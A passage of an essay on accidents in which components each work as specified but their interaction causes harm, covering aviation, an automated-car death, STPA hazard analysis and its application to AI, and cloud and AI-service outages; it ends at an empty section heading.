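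It isn't clear that the Tupolev's crew broke their specification, because the specification itself was unclear. The BFU listed their decision to keep descending as an immediate cause, but it also found that the rules and instructions for TCAS were incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes the effect of ambiguity in the international rules, which national regulators and equipment manufacturers had interpreted differently.

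The case also contains ordinary faults. The controller acted too late to ensure the required separation. Flight International reported that about 30 seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock when it was at about ten o'clock. For years, managers at his company had tolerated one controller working alone on quiet nights while another rested.

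The answer to all three questions is yes. TCAS and, belatedly, the controller represented the danger of a collision, both had the job of preventing one, and both acted while there was still time. An interaction accident can therefore happen even when every answer is yes. No component represented the combination of the two instructions. It was up to the people who wrote the rules to address that combination, and a clear order of priority would have settled which instruction to follow.

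### Three brakes in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the report by the US transport accident investigator (NTSB), identifies the car as a Volvo to which Uber had added an experimental driving system. A human operator sat in the driver's seat.

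The driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, but kept reclassifying her. The article *Blind Spot* explains that each change reset its tracking, so it did not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, when the car was travelling at 40 miles an hour and had about 21 metres to go. It then began to slow the car gently, and a second later it alerted the operator.

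Volvo had fitted the car with an emergency brake and a monitor for the driver's alertness at the factory, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. Uber said it disabled the brake because the two systems were not compatible at the time, according to Streetsblog USA. Uber's developers had also disabled their own system's emergency braking and steering because it behaved erratically. That left only the operator to brake in an emergency, and Fortune (2019) reported that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

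Each of the first two decisions makes some sense by itself. Two programs that can both brake a car may well conflict, and a car that stops hard for things that aren't there endangers the traffic behind it. But both decisions relied on the human operator, who was the only one left to brake, and Uber had switched off the device that might have detected that the operator wasn't paying attention.

Tempe is still the weakest of the four examples of parts working as specified. The driving system failed to recognise a person in the road, which a test of that system alone could have revealed by wheeling a bicycle across a track at night. The operator was not doing her job. The interaction lies in how Uber removed the protections that could have compensated for these ordinary faults.

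The driving system predicted the collision only in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator was responsible for preventing it and might have had time to brake if she had been watching the road. It is harder to tell whether the factory brake would have stopped the car in time, but that brake could not engage.

### Whether the software failed

According to KPBS (2019), federal investigators found that the Uber car did not recognise Herzberg as a jaywalking pedestrian. If nobody had specified that the software must recognise jaywalkers, an engineer could claim that it met its specification. This seems absurd, and it points to a serious objection to the whole category of interaction accidents. After any accident, somebody can write down a requirement that would have prevented it, then call the component that lacked the requirement faulty. On this view, "no component failed" means only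 that the specification omitted such a requirement.

Mars Polar Lander is a good test case because investigators described its failure in different terms. Leveson writes that its components satisfied their specified requirements and that the error lay in the design of the system. JPL's board called it a software error. Spaceflight Now reported that Thomas Young, who led a separate review of NASA's Mars programme, blamed "inadequate software design and systems tests".

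The software met its own specification, which required it to act on two consecutive readings from any good sensor and did not prohibit the use of old readings. But it violated the system's requirements, which did prohibit this. Anyone who claims that the software did or didn't fail therefore has to say which document they are judging it against.

The distinction still has practical consequences if we hold the specification fixed as it stood before the accident, though the objection is right that the label depends on the specification. JPL's board explained that tests of individual software units check stated requirements. The requirement about old sensor data was missing, so nobody tested it. The same program would have passed more tests of the same kind, however thorough. Finding the problem required either someone who knew how the legs behaved or a test that included the legs.

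To write the missing requirement, a programmer would still have to know that an unfolding leg produces a false signal. So even if the gap was in the specification rather than the software, somebody writing the specification had to consider the system as a whole. As with the overloaded transformer, the problem could also have been fixed in more than one place. The mechanical engineers might have found a sensor that ignored the jolt, or the programmers might have started reading the sensors later.

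Leveson goes further and doubts that "failure" makes sense for software at all. A program is pure design and doesn't wear out as hardware does, so all its errors were there from the start. This is a useful warning against treating a program like a pump that breaks at random at some hourly rate. But if software cannot fail by definition, nearly every software accident automatically counts as an interaction accident. A program that adds two numbers when its specification requires subtraction is faulty in the ordinary sense.

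The definition affects how one reads her evidence. She found some aspects of system accidents in all five spacecraft accidents she studied. Yet Mars Climate Orbiter was lost after somebody used English units instead of metric ones in a file, and a Milstar satellite ended up in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant. Her accounts of how several organisations missed these mistakes are convincing, but the mistakes themselves look like component faults.

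### How often, and compared with what

Leveson writes that most software-related accidents have been system accidents. Case reports can't establish this, because investigators write them about losses large enough to deserve an investigation. Harmless interactions and small losses are therefore rarely recorded, and nobody counts the systems that have the same flaw but have not yet had an accident.

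The reactor example shows how long a flaw can go unnoticed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a batch takes eight hours and that leaving the controls unchanged is dangerous for only five minutes of it. An alarm at a random moment then has a 1 in 96 chance of causing an accident. With one alarm a month, the plant would run for eight years on average before its first accident. One accident report is not enough to tell whether ten plants have this flaw or ten thousand.

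Counts of causes also depend on which explanation an investigator picks. Leveson gives the example of an American Airlines jet that turned towards mountains near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot wanted a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R", which was its label on his chart but selected a different beacon in the aircraft's computer. She lists seven explanations for this step, each complete on its own, including a pilot who didn't check his course, a computer that gave him no warning, an airline that hadn't trained him for duplicate names, and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. A statistician who recorded only the pilot's failure to check his course would count the accident among the 70 to 80% that investigators attribute to operator error. Leveson finds that figure unsurprising, because workers depart from written procedures all the time and an investigator can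 always find one who did.

Investigators of the same collision may focus on different things. *Final Report*, a later review of the Überlingen collision, extended the BFU's work by examining what had shaped the controller's dealings with the two crews and with neighbouring control centres.

Reports are also poor evidence about what a different design would have done. Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. That may be true, but Uber developed the software after learning what had gone wrong, and handling that one scene correctly is little evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one. Leveson argues that at Bhopal, the Indian pesticide plant where a gas leak in 1984 led to the worst industrial accident in history, years of cost-cutting had left so little margin for error that if the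 actual slip hadn't caused a disaster, another would have. A similar leak there a year earlier makes this plausible, but nobody can test it.

A remedy that would have prevented one accident can cause another. At Kletz's reactor, an instruction to turn the cooling water fully on after any alarm would have saved the batch, but if the next alarm had been for a burst water pipe, the same instruction would have flooded the plant.

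## Hazard analysis that starts from the whole system

Engineers use hazard analysis to find dangers like those at Kletz's reactor while a plant is still being designed. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson based on STAMP, an engineer starts from the losses people want to avoid and works down to the parts, without first assuming that any part fails.

The worked solution for the reactor in *An STPA Primer* (2013) includes two rules. The water valve must be fully open before the catalyst valve opens, and the catalyst valve must be fully closed before the water valve closes. The real software had neither rule. Engineers often leave out rules about closing order even when they have thought of the opening order.

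### The four steps, applied to the chargers

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. Take the invented neighbourhood, where the forecasting, charging and connection services each do their job, but 400 cars drawing 7 kW each overload a 1,500 kW transformer at 2 a.m. Suppose household appliances use another 300 kW at night.

The analyst begins with *losses*, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. Drivers don't want an empty car in the morning (L-1), residents don't want a power cut (L-2), and the network company doesn't want a ruined transformer (L-3). A *hazard* is a condition of the whole system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. The neighbourhood has two:

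- H-1: The neighbourhood draws more power than its supply can carry (L-2, L-3).
- H-2: A car has too little charge when its driver needs it (L-1).

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to keep components and failures off this list. "A charger sticks on" is only one possible cause of H-1, and an analyst who starts there may never look for others. "Cars are charging" doesn't belong on the list either, because the system must be in that state to be useful. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the neighbourhood must never draw more than 1,500 kW. The analysis therefore includes the total load from the start, although none of the three services has a variable for it.

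In the second step, the analyst draws the *control structure*, a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. Commands go down and feedback comes up. The charging service sends start and stop commands to each charger and receives the battery's charge level. The connection service allows or refuses a charger. The forecasting service sends no commands, so the diagram shows its output entering from the side.

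The analyst then makes controllers responsible for meeting the constraints, and works out what information each one needs and what feedback would provide it. In the handbook's example, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes in a skid. To detect a skid, it needs a measurement of wheel speed.

No controller in the neighbourhood can enforce the 1,500 kW limit. The charging service can make cars wait but doesn't receive a measurement of the load. The network company may have a measurement but can't send the chargers a command. This step exposes the gap because the analyst starts with a job and looks for a controller that can do it. The three separate checks missed it because each started with a service and tested whether it did its own job.

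The third step is to find *unsafe control actions*, commands that lead to a hazard in some context. They come in four types, shown here for the command "start charging":

| Type | In the neighbourhood | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A car gets no start command before its driver leaves | H-2 |
| Given | A car starts when the load is within 7 kW of the limit | H-1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | A second group of cars starts before the first has finished | H-1 |
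| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Charging stops when the battery is half full | H-2 |

Each entry must include a context, because a command that was always unsafe would not be in the design. The contexts also show what information a controller needs. The charging service cannot detect when the load is within 7 kW of the limit.

In the fourth step, the analyst writes *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might not take effect. The charging service might start charging a car at the wrong moment because it has no load measurement, or because its measurement is ten minutes old and 200 cars could have started charging since. Two charging companies might each count only their own cars. A charger told to wait might lose its internet connection and return to a stored 2 a.m. schedule. STPA also covers ordinary failures, such as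 a broken meter.

The analysis then leads to a design with three parts:

- Constraint: the neighbourhood never draws more than 1,500 kW.
- Controller: a load controller, run by the network company, that can make any charger wait.
- Feedback: the load at the transformer every few seconds, the number of cars waiting, and the time each driver leaves.

The appliances leave 1,200 kW for cars, enough for 171 at a time. The controller can charge all 400 in three groups and finish by 5 a.m.

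The load controller needs the same analysis. Suppose its designers set any charger that loses contact to fall back to 3 kW, because 400 chargers at 3 kW draw 1,200 kW in total. If only the 229 waiting chargers lose contact, they add 687 kW to the 1,197 kW that the first group is drawing. With the appliances, the load stays at 2,184 kW until the controller stops the first group. The designers could make disconnected chargers wait instead, but some drivers might then wake up to an empty battery. STPA shows which loss each option could lead to, but people still have to choose between the options.

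### Methods that start from broken parts

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a system and the ways each could fail, then trace the effects up through the system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) used a version that scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores. In a car that brakes automatically, a failure to switch back to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 out of a possible 125.

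An FMEA of the neighbourhood would include a charger that sticks on, which adds 7 kW, and a forecast that never arrives, which leaves cars uncharged. Neither failure produces the 2,800 kW load, which occurs while every part is working.

A *fault tree* starts instead with an unwanted event, such as an overloaded transformer. The engineer works backwards, using "and" and "or" to join the events that could cause it, and often estimates a probability for each. This is the right starting point, but the events in the tree are usually failures, and 400 chargers all starting on schedule isn't a failure. A thoughtful engineer could still add that event, though the method doesn't specifically prompt them to.

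Leveson and Thomas describe a case from Washington state in which a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the cars travelled by ferry, they moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. The ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Nothing had broken, and an engineer checking the device for failures would have had no reason to consider ferry travel.

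A diagram in a presentation for INCOSE, a systems engineering society, assigns failures that endanger nobody to FMEA and dangers that involve no failure to STPA. It shows several methods for failures that are dangerous. The ferry is an example of danger without failure, if a traffic jam counts as a loss.

### Comparisons on the same system

Leveson reports several comparisons in the primer, all favourable to STPA. One involved a blood gas analyser, a medical device that the US regulator had recalled after a serious incident. A team had spent a year on the original FMEA and found 75 hazardous scenarios, none of which led to the recall. One person using STPA found 175 in two weeks, including nine that led to the behaviour behind the recall. However, the person using STPA may have known about the recall, and the number of scenarios depends partly on how finely an analyst divides them.

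A test by the Electric Power Research Institute avoided hindsight. Experts in each hazard analysis method analysed the same nuclear plant design without knowing that a plant of that design had already had an accident. Only the STPA analysis included the scenario that led to the accident. This is probably the primer's best evidence for STPA, although it rests on one accident.

Analysts at Japan's space agency applied STPA to an unmanned cargo spacecraft and found everything in the fault tree that NASA required, as well as problems with the software, the design, and the interactions between astronauts, the spacecraft's software and two ground teams. Sulaman and colleagues report that researchers using STPA identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official analysis documents for a procedure that lets one aircraft pass another over the Atlantic. Two people spent three months applying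 STPA to a US missile defence system that others had already analysed by standard methods. They found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months.

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA identified all the scenarios those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who developed STPA had carried out or taken part in the earlier comparisons. Sulaman's team therefore did its own, comparing STPA with FMEA on a system that used radar and cameras to warn a driver of a collision, then braked if the driver didn't respond. Sulaman had already applied STPA to this system. *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, by Sulaman et al., reports that the first step identified 14 inadequate commands or events. Beer, who had not reviewed those results, applied FMEA using the same documents.

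The two analyses took about the same time. Sulaman matched the hazards on the two lists, and Beer checked the matches and found one more. They then sorted the hazards into five kinds, including software errors, human errors and component interactions, because STPA's developers claimed an advantage on those three. They concluded that the two methods gave similar results. One possible reason is that Beer's version of FMEA already covered software and interface errors. Each method also had only one analyst, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the person using it.

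*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared groups using STPA, FMEA and fault trees. Those using STPA were on average 12% more effective than those using FMEA and 21% more effective than those using fault trees, but they took 22 minutes longer than the FMEA group. Participants found no method significantly easier to use or understand.

Other reviewers also favour STPA. Teikari, who compared methods for nuclear control systems at the Finnish research centre VTT, wrote that in some systems it had revealed faults that traditional methods missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* prefers it to functional hazard analysis for interacting systems that depend heavily on software. Together, the comparisons make it likely that analysts find more interaction problems with STPA, but the results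 differ on how many more. The claim that STPA also costs much less is doubtful, because neither the experiment nor Sulaman and Beer's study found any saving.

### Uses on AI systems

The companies that develop the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which describe how they identify and limit risks. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, observed that these frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts but no systematic method of finding hazards. He applied STPA and found that it can identify causes of harm that an unstructured analysis may miss, though he thinks another systematic method might have led to similar results.

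Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for analysing whole systems in *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title refers to "area under the curve", a common measure of a model's performance. They argue that a model's scores for accuracy, fairness or alignment describe a component. They consider good scores necessary but not enough to establish that the system is safe, because accidents can happen even when every component follows its specification. Putting many functions into one large model doesn't solve this, since the varied inputs and human decisions are still there.

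One of their examples is a model that helped decide which patients in the United States should receive extra care. It estimated how ill people were from their past healthcare costs. Because Black patients spend far less than others with equivalent conditions, it underestimated their needs. The mistake was in the model's task, so this is a weaker example of harm from interacting components than the ferry. But a benchmark for predicting costs would have missed this harm too, because the model could have predicted costs perfectly and still underestimated those needs.

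Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future AI because they think these questions distract from real systems. An analyst can use STPA without taking that position, since a loss can be anything that stakeholders find unacceptable and the analysis can start before anyone has built the system.

Language models can do some of this work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a system with only 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. The paper raises concerns about exponential growth, though its estimate works out to a constant 16 scenarios per control action. In the tool it presents, engineers write the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. A language model then drafts the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios,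 and an engineer removes mistakes and adds anything missing. In two earlier attempts by other researchers, at most about half of the model's output was correct.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) automates the first three steps and then derives a safety constraint from each unsafe control action. For every command in the control structure, a program creates four blanks, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each blank or explain why it doesn't apply, so none is skipped. But the model writes the hazards and the control structure freely. If it leaves out the transformer at that stage, the program creates no blanks for the transformer.

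Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to their own tool. They identified ways such tools can mislead people, such as citing a safety standard that doesn't exist or writing "the system should be safe", which nobody can test. The analysis gave them eight rules for running the tool. When the tool analysed its own design, it recovered all eight with two strong language models but only three with a weaker pair. They report that an earlier apparent jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

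### Labour, boundaries and disagreement

The most common objection is that the analysis takes too much labour. Mylius responds by citing a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the judgement was made in hindsight, and Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, also co-wrote Google's account. Mylius also suggests starting with the worst losses and reusing parts of the analysis for similar products.

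*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduces a version of STPA that also covers how developers build a machine-learning component and how its internal parts work. In the paper's comparison, this version revealed more hazards, causes and remedies than ordinary STPA, but the analysis was more complex and took longer. An analyst can therefore save time by using a coarser model, at the risk of missing some of these.

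The choice of boundary can matter even more. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and recommend including the parts its designers can control. Suppose four companies each charge the cars of 100 homes in the neighbourhood, and none of them controls the transformer. A company that checks the transformer anyway finds that its own cars draw 700 kW, or 1,000 kW with every home's appliances, well under the limit. All four analyses could report no danger while the combined load reached 3,100 kW. The consequence gap would remain because each analysis left out the other companies' cars.

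The handbook offers a partial remedy because the losses it considers can involve surroundings that the designers don't control. A company that counts the neighbours as stakeholders would list a power cut as a loss and would have reason to ask what else was drawing power, but it would need figures from its competitors to find out. Leveson and Thomas's air traffic example shows how an authority can manage the combined effect of separate companies' decisions. If every airline chose the best schedule for itself, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 p.m., so air traffic control manages safety and total traffic, even when this makes some flights less convenient.

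Two analysts can also reach different results from the same boundary. Tetteh and colleagues' program at first reported total disagreement between language models because the models had given the same controllers different names. Some disagreements between analysts may also be about wording, but others will be about substance. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps.

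For the third step, Thomas developed tables that list every combination of the conditions a controller has to consider. In the primer's version for Kletz's reactor, the plant is normal or faulty, and the water and catalyst valves are each open or closed. That makes eight combinations, and opening the catalyst valve is hazardous in six of them. Listing every combination keeps engineers from overlooking one by accident, though they can still dispute any row. However, the table covers only the conditions that someone has included, and according to the primer, nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete.

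There is also little evidence that STPA reduces accidents. The comparisons mostly measure the number of scenarios or requirements, or the time taken. The nuclear plant and blood gas analyser cases come closest to such evidence because they involve real events, but neither shows what would have happened if the designers had used STPA from the start.

It would be hard to test directly whether STPA reduces accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of systems have a serious accident each year and that STPA halves this. Researchers would need to follow about 4,700 systems with STPA and 4,700 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the most appropriate guide when records are sparse and the damage could be severe. That is a fair reason to use STPA, but it doesn't show how much safer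 STPA makes a system.

### Services combined on demand

The services Drexler describes could form a new combination for each client, perhaps for only a few minutes. An engineer who spends two minutes on each of 320 scenarios needs 10 hours and 40 minutes to review them. A language model can write the scenarios faster, but somebody still has to check them, and a driver who plugs in at midnight can't wait for that review.

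Analysts can reuse part of the analysis when a service changes. The losses and hazards don't refer to any particular service, so H-1 still applies after a household changes its charging company. The load controller can also stay in place. An analyst can assume that a new service might send any command at any time, then check that the controller still keeps the load under 1,500 kW. If it does, the service's internal workings don't matter, as with the fixed limit in a charger's contract.

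This works because all the power passes through one transformer and the network company can make chargers wait. When several navigation services each send drivers down the same quiet street, there is no similar point of control unless the council closes the road. Somebody would have to address effects like that by analysing new combinations of services as they appear or by limiting which services may combine.

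A new service can also create a hazard that wasn't on the original list. Suppose a company starts selling power from car batteries back to the network when prices are high. The 400 cars could supply 2,800 kW. The neighbourhood's appliances would use 300 kW of that, and the other 2,500 kW would flow out through the transformer. H-1 covers only power that the neighbourhood draws, so the analyst would have to go back to the first step.

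## Failures between working systems in deployed software

Learning how common harmful combinations are requires counting real failures. This is easier in software than in most fields because cloud providers publish reports on their worst outages and open-source developers keep public lists of bugs.

### One cloud outage in five

*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) counts what it calls cross-system interaction failures, in which one system's request to another goes wrong although each behaves correctly by its own specification. It excludes cases where the second system broke down.

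One example is a Google outage. A monitor that was no longer registered reported that the system for identifying users was using zero resources. A quota program treated the zero as the expected load and cut the system's allowance. The system went down, which affected YouTube and Gmail.

Tang and colleagues collected 55 public incident reports: 20 recent ones each from Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and all 15 of Amazon's detailed summaries. They judged that interactions between systems had caused 11 of the 55 incidents, or 20%. These 11 lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services. Even a random sample this small would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 32%.

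Leveson wrote that most software-related accidents have been system accidents, which is compatible with the 20% figure because she included interactions inside a single system and between software and people. Tang and colleagues also left out cases in which systems compete for the same hardware. They wouldn't count 400 chargers that overload one transformer, because the chargers never request anything from each other. The 20% therefore covers only mismatches at interfaces, and the share for consequence gaps of every kind could well be higher.

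### Types of mismatch

Public incident reports seldom explain a failure down to the code, so Tang and colleagues also studied seven free programs that companies often run together to store and process large amounts of data. They found 1,428 serious, resolved faults whose reports named at least two of the programs, and drew 360 at random. Two people labelled each one separately. A third of them, 120, were interaction failures. That is a third of the reports that mention two programs, not of all faults. (The paper's introduction gives 37%, which matches 39 of 105 cases in an older collection that the team also examined.)

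In 61 of the 120 cases, the programs handled data in incompatible ways. For example, Spark, which analyses data, rejected any file with a negative size, while HDFS, which stores files, gave compressed files a size of −1. Either convention is reasonable, but together they made Spark's jobs fail on compressed files.

Another 39 cases involved settings or monitoring. Often one program silently ignored or overwrote a setting that was supposed to govern how it worked with another. The remaining 20 concerned scheduling and resource sharing. For example, Flink, which processes streams of data, requested computing capacity from a program called YARN every half second. For a large job, YARN needed longer than that to respond, so Flink repeated its outstanding requests and added more, until YARN had thousands of requests and was overloaded.

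### Repairs on one side

Developers merged code to fix 115 of the 120 failures. In 46 of these, they added a check or handled an error without repairing the interaction itself. For instance, Spark's developers changed their rule to accept −1. This solved the problem for Spark, but any other program that reads files from HDFS could still fail in the same way.

In all but one case, the developers of the program that made the request wrote the fix. Their program's jobs were failing, and changing the other program might have broken it for its other users.

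More than half of the fixes were in small modules that connect one program to another, which make up less than 5% of Flink's code. These modules seem a good place to test, but only 6% of Spark's integration tests involved another system it depended on. In a simple test, Tang and colleagues wrote 422 values through one interface of Spark or Hive, a related database program, and read them back through another, which revealed 15 discrepancies. Developers acknowledged nine but confirmed only two as bugs. They pointed out that users could remove many of the others by changing settings, though one of Spark's interfaces alone has more than 350 settings.

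### Bugs around the proofs

A mathematical proof covers every run of a program, which no test can do. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with computer-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers. The proofs cover the protocol, the rules the servers follow to keep the copies consistent.

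The team spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols and found none. In four widely used systems without such proofs, one year of bug reports included 12 protocol errors. The comparison is rough, since those systems are much larger and have many more users, but it suggests that the proofs prevented protocol errors.

But the team found 16 bugs elsewhere. Three were in the tools that check the proofs and two were in specifications. The other 11 were in or around the *shim layer*, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim layer assumed that a single read from the network would return a whole request, so it failed when a request arrived in pieces. Chapar's assumed that the network would never deliver a message twice, so a repeated message could overwrite a newer update with an old one. Verdi also removed its old backup before safely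 writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

In terms of assume-guarantee contracts, the proved code met its guarantee, but nobody had shown that its assumptions held. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof requires, but the network they had chosen doesn't behave that way.

One of the 11 bugs was in code generated automatically from the proved part. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, this code ran out of memory while listing what the server had missed. The proof had no variable for memory, much as the charging service has none for the transformer.

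The specification bugs are harder to classify. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer ignored repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers didn't consider this a bug, because their specification didn't require the program to count each request only once. In a payment system, though, the same behavior could charge a customer twice. One of the tool bugs was clearer. After the proving program crashed, another tool reported that any program had passed.

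Three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to estimate how common such errors are. But the code at these boundaries was only a few hundred lines in each case, so testing it thoroughly is feasible. The team's own tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs, though the team wrote those tests after finding the bugs. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* likewise argues that working code for Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, is only as sound as its programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

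### Amazon's missing address

On the night of 19 October 2025, many programs lost contact with DynamoDB, an Amazon database that much of the company's cloud depends on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) traces this to the software that maintains the database's entry in DNS, the internet's address book. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, carry out the plans from separate locations, so that one copy can fail without harm.

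1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It was, but the Enactor then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and wrote its old plan over the new one. It didn't repeat its check.
4. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up and deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come into use.

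This left the address record empty. The deletion also blocked every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to restore the record by hand, which took more than two and a half hours.

The Enactor did have the latent defect that AWS calls the cause, since it checked its plan once and relied on the result for too long. But a single Enactor could never have produced the empty record, so testing one alone would not have revealed the problem. Amazon ran three Enactors for reliability, which made the collision between them possible. Redundancy caused a similar problem in the control system of NASA's experimental aircraft.

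The failures that followed came more from how systems interacted. Amazon also rents out virtual servers, and each physical machine that hosts them has to renew a lease with a management program every few minutes. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. When the database came back, the management program tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines before the program could catch up. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes a class of failures like this, in which a fault spreads between components and keeps reproducing itself.

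Later that morning, a health checker began testing new servers before their network settings had reached them. It found them unreachable, removed them from service and put them back when the next check succeeded. These repeated changes overloaded the checker. The overload triggered an automatic switch that took more capacity out of service, including working machines. The checker assessed machines one at a time and had no variable for how much capacity would be left.

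AWS's remedy is to limit how much capacity one load balancer, a program that spreads traffic across servers, can remove in this way. Like the 3.75 kW limit for chargers, this works without anyone predicting why the checks might fail.

Some customers couldn't report the trouble because the support site locked out legitimate users. The site had moved to another region as designed, but a program that supplied account details sent it invalid answers. The site's designers had planned for that program to stop responding, but not for it to respond incorrectly. The outage also affected people who may never have heard of DynamoDB. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

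### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors. It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or an automated program (a bot). Every few minutes, a database query produces a new file of the model's inputs, called features.

According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the database's permissions on 18 November so that users could see the details of tables they already had access to. The query asked for the columns of a table without naming a database, because until then only one database had been visible. Now it returned the same columns from a second one as well. The software that routes traffic had reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the new file exceeded that. The software had no way of handling the error, so it crashed. (Cloudflare writes that the file doubled and that it normally used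 about 60 features. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so the number of features must have grown by more than that.)

The crash was an ordinary latent bug, which an engineer could have found by giving the software a file with 201 features. The file grew because of an interaction between the new permissions and the query. The permissions were accurate, and so was the query's answer, but the answer no longer meant what the file's designers had assumed. If the software had rejected the file and kept the last good one, the interaction would probably have done little harm. ThousandEyes monitored the outage from outside, and its *Cloudflare outage analysis November 18 2025* (2025) describes the root cause as a component-level failure. That description fits the crash but leaves out why the file grew.

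An automated test detected the problem within minutes, but engineers needed almost three hours to stop the bad files. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so the query sometimes ran on an updated part and sometimes didn't. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on somebody else's machines, also went down at the same time by coincidence.

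Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, websites that blocked bots turned away many real visitors.

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google had described hidden dependencies of this kind ten years earlier, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They warned that dependencies on data can be harder to detect than dependencies between pieces of code, and that changing one input to a model can change everything else about how it behaves. The Cloudflare outage illustrates the first warning. Tang and colleagues' count also supports it, since disagreements about data were the largest group, and they cite a study in which inconsistent data formats caused 21% of incidents in Microsoft's cloud. Neither count separates machine learning from other software, so they confirm the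 problem only for data dependencies in general.

### Three changes to an AI service

Sculley's second warning applies to a case from spring 2026. For several weeks, users complained that Claude Code, a tool that writes software using Anthropic's Claude models, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasoned by default before answering, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. The change worked as intended, but users preferred better answers to shorter pauses, so Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. The change was a poor choice that involved no bug or interaction between systems.

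The second change, on 26 March, had a bug. It was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but it cleared the reasoning at every later turn as well. The model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions. Anthropic believes this also used up customers' allowances faster, because the system could no longer reuse stored text.

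The third change is the closest to a consequence gap. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the length of the model's messages. Weeks of earlier tests had shown no loss, but combined with other changes to the instructions, the limit made the model worse at programming. Anthropic found this only after it removed lines one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction four days after adding it.

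The changes reached different users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Two unrelated experiments also made the memory bug hard to reproduce. That bug had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Afterwards, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code. The newer one found the bug when given the code from the other relevant repositories, while the older one missed it.

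An earlier report, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. In both reports, the AI service kept running, but its quality suffered for weeks. Neither involves interactions between AI services, which researchers have mostly studied in experiments.

### The outages of November 2026

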